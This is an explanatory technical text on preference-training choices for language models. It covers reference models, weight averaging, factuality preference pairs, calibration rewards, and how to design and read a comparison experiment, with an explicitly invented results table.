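When preference training runs in several rounds, the choice of reference model matters as much as $\beta$. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a reference fixed at the starting model keeps the trained model close to it in every round. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, small changes can add up to a large one. The moving reference gave better results on the training tasks, but a fixed one is safer for other abilities. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses a moving reference, so a developer who copies its recipe over several rounds trains without a fixed one.

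### Averaging the weights of two models

Another option is to train as usual and then average the parameters of the models from before and after:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Averaging takes no further training, and a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared it with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank updates and distillation from the earlier model. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the model's reward rose, its reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Every method recovered some of the lost ability but gave up some reward, and averaging gave nearly the best trade-off throughout.

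They also compared averaging with replaying pretraining text during RLHF, a method close to the imitation term in InstructGPT. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They attribute this to the replayed text covering only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Lin and colleagues think this happens because the lower layers of the network do work that all tasks share, so mixing two versions of those layers gives the model a wider range of useful features. They therefore split the network into three parts and searched for the best $\alpha$ for each. With an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, this raised the win rate of the chat model Zephyr-7B from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. In their formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change made by preference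 training. That is probably too little in general, so a developer should try the whole range of values.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) also measured calibration, but they averaged the pretrained model with the final instruct model, which partly undoes all post-training, including SFT. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, IFEval measures how often the model follows explicit instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic text.

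| Share of instruct weights | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model was more accurate than either parent and had half the instruct model's calibration error, but it followed far fewer instructions and lost all of the safety gain. Even a 10% share of pretrained weights removed most of that gain, although the IFEval score barely changed. Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the public pretrained one, but in their Qwen2.5-7B results one merge scored slightly lower on safety than the pretrained model (57.8 against 60.3). Even if their claim held, merging could still make a product that runs on the instruct model less safe.

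Llama-3.1-8B did better. With a 90% share of instruct weights, its ECE on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy.

Averaging leaves some overconfidence because extreme probabilities change little when the raw scores change. Suppose training raised a model's confidence from 70% to 99.98%, and the raw scores change in proportion to the weights. Keeping half the weight change leaves the confidence at 99.1%, and keeping a fifth leaves it at 92%.

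*EpiCaR* (2026), which trains models to judge their own reasoning, uses this kind of merge as the baseline to beat. The most relevant merge for deciding on the imitation term is between the SFT and DPO models, because it would undo only preference training and keep what SFT taught about instructions and safety. Lin and colleagues made this merge but did not measure its calibration. Merging takes so little compute that any developer with both checkpoints can do so.

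### Preference pairs chosen for factual accuracy

Factuality-based pairs are meant to change which claims the model makes, whereas the methods so far preserve something it already had. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built such pairs without human raters. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the model, used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into claims, and scored each answer for truthfulness. They then trained the model with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

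One way of computing the score was to check each claim against Wikipedia. The other was to turn the claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, sample 20 answers from a model and use the share that matched the most common one. The second method needs no reference text, but it can't correct a misconception that the model states consistently.

On biographies, the trained model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's RLHF version of the same base model, and on medical questions it was 40% lower. Part of that difference may come from Llama-2-chat's general training, so the SFT model that DPO started from is the fairer comparison. Compared with that model, only training on the Wikipedia-based pairs produced more correct claims and fewer false ones on both tasks.

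A score based only on the share of true claims rewards brevity, because one safe claim scores as well as fifty correct ones. In their DPO runs, Chen and colleagues countered this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. In reinforcement learning they used a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda_d\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

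Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that a search-based checker supports. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third discourages changing the subject. An early model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one sentence about Wildes, an immigration lawyer, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law. With all three parts, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points on average over six benchmarks, and answers contained 23% more correct claims.

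These effects on factual accuracy are much larger than any that experiments have found for the imitation term. However, achieving them requires a checker, which a developer can also use to choose the text for imitation.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer who cares mainly about confidence can train it directly. Parikh and colleagues add a penalty to DPO based on the average of $|c - z|$, where $c$ is the model's confidence in a token and $z$ is 1 if the token is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because $z$ can only be 0 or 1, they replace it in training with a smooth function of the difference between the probabilities of the correct token and the most probable other token.

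Across the five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.250 with DPO to 0.212 with CATTO, and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.5%. When the models were trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.279 to 0.222. An ECE of 0.21 is still poor. All the tasks were multiple-choice or classification, and all the models were versions of Qwen3-4B.

The theory behind CATTO is also weaker than it looks. Parikh and colleagues prove that ECE is never larger than the average gap, so a small gap guarantees a small ECE. But the gap is not a proper scoring rule, and lowering it can raise ECE. If the model that is right about 70 of 100 capitals reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100% confidence, the gap falls to 0.30 while ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. CATTO's smooth version also favors certainty in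 this example. The improvement in the experiments may come from teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would show this, but the main results include only accuracy and ECE.

A reward based on the Brier score avoids this problem. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, describe work by Damani and colleagues (2025) that adds such a score to the usual reward for a correct answer. With stated confidence $c$, one simple version is

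$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%. Its score also rises as it becomes more accurate, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict in principle.

Liu and Wang found that training a model to make true claims and training it to state its confidence accurately do conflict in practice when the answers are long. As the model improved, giving every claim high confidence was an easy way to raise the joint reward. The differences in reward between sampled answers also came mostly from their content, which obscured the signal about confidence. They therefore trained the two separately. They first used DPO to compare answers that made the same claims with different stated confidences. They then used reinforcement learning to reward true claims, without training on the tokens that stated confidence.

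*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* likewise puts confidence into the preference pairs. Its modified DPO loss has its own coefficient, 1.0 for Llama-3-8B and 0.5 for Mistral-7B, so a developer using this method still has to tune a weight.

### Designing the test

No published experiment compares these options on the same model and data, so a developer has to run the comparison. Every arm should start from the same checkpoint, and every DPO arm should use the same preference pairs:

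- SFT only, on checked demonstrations
- DPO only
- DPO with an imitation term on the preferred responses
- DPO with an imitation term on the checked demonstrations
- DPO, then SFT on the checked demonstrations

The checked demonstrations should include abstentions for questions the model can't answer. The third and fourth arms separate the effect of the term from the effect of the text. With three weights for each of those arms, the test needs nine training runs. Repeating the best setting in each arm with two more random seeds brings the total to 19. Merging the SFT and DPO models provides another arm and requires no further training.

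Developers should compare the arms at an equal win rate. A heavy imitation term weakens preference training, and a model with less preference training may make fewer false claims for that reason alone. Suppose DPO reaches a 60% win rate against the starting model with 26% false answers, and DPO with the term reaches 55% with 22%. If an earlier DPO checkpoint also had a 55% win rate and 22% false answers, stopping sooner would have given the same result. Saving checkpoints throughout each run lets the developer pick the one closest to a target win rate set in advance. The match can only be approximate, because with 1,000 prompts a win rate of 60% has a standard error of 1.5 points.

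The number of factual questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers are false, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{5000}} \approx 0.0057$$

With 5,000 questions and a hallucination rate of 20%, the standard error of the rate is about 0.6 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.8 points if they answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions makes the estimate of the difference more precise. If the first model alone hallucinates on 6% of the questions and the second alone on 4%, the two-point difference has a standard error of 0.45 points.

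The test should include questions on popular misconceptions, because raters may share those misconceptions. A subset of 500 such questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. This calculation should treat each answer, rather than each claim, as one unit, because claims within one long answer tend to be right or wrong together.

These figures cover only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. If scores vary between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points however many questions there are, and only training with more seeds reduces it.

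Each arm's results should include accuracy, hallucination rate, abstention rate, ECE and AUROC, because these measures can move in different directions. On biographies, Liu and Wang raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. On FactBench, another benchmark, both ECE and AUROC improved.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this table are invented. The table compares five trained models and their starting model on 5,000 factual questions, which the models could decline to answer. The four DPO models have the same win rate against the starting model. Confidence, ECE and AUROC cover only the questions each model answered.

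| Arm (invented data) | Win rate | Correct | False | Abstained | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 53% | 22% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| SFT only | 52% | 53% | 21% | 26% | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 60% | 56% | 26% | 18% | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| DPO + preferred responses | 60% | 58% | 28% | 14% | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| DPO + checked demonstrations | 60% | 56% | 20% | 24% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
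| DPO, then SFT | 60% | 55% | 20% | 25% | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

DPO made the model more popular but also more prone to false answers. Adding a term for imitating the preferred responses did not fix this. The model trained with the term abstained less than the one trained with DPO alone, so it gave two points more correct answers and two points more false ones. If a false answer harms the user as much as a correct one helps, the two models are equally good, and the term isn't worth adding.

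Imitating checked demonstrations cut false answers by six points without reducing correct ones. The drop is about seven standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it, though the developer should confirm it with the other seeds. ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.13 entirely because the model was right on 74% of the questions it answered instead of 68%. Mean confidence stayed at 0.87 and AUROC at 0.70.

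SFT after DPO did equally well on false answers, and its correct answers fell by one point, which is within the margin of error. It also lowered confidence to 0.76 and raised AUROC to 0.78. If the product uses confidence to decide when to look something up or ask a person, the developer should choose this arm. Otherwise, the fourth arm's imitation term is enough and needs only one training stage.

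The same table could support several wrong conclusions:

- Reading only the "Correct" column makes imitation of preferred responses look best, although it also has the most false answers.
- Reading only ECE suggests that the term on checked demonstrations made the model better at judging its answers. The unchanged confidence and AUROC show that it didn't.
- Reading only the "False" column hides how much of the improvement came from silence. Here all six points moved to abstentions.
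- ECE and AUROC can change because the models answered different questions. Recomputing both on the questions that every arm answered removes this effect.
- In tests with long answers, a lower hallucination rate may reflect shorter answers, so the number of true claims belongs in the table too.
- The best of three weights will look better than a single DPO run partly by luck. The developer should choose the weight on validation questions, give DPO the same number of tries with different values of $\beta$, and use the 5,000 test questions once.
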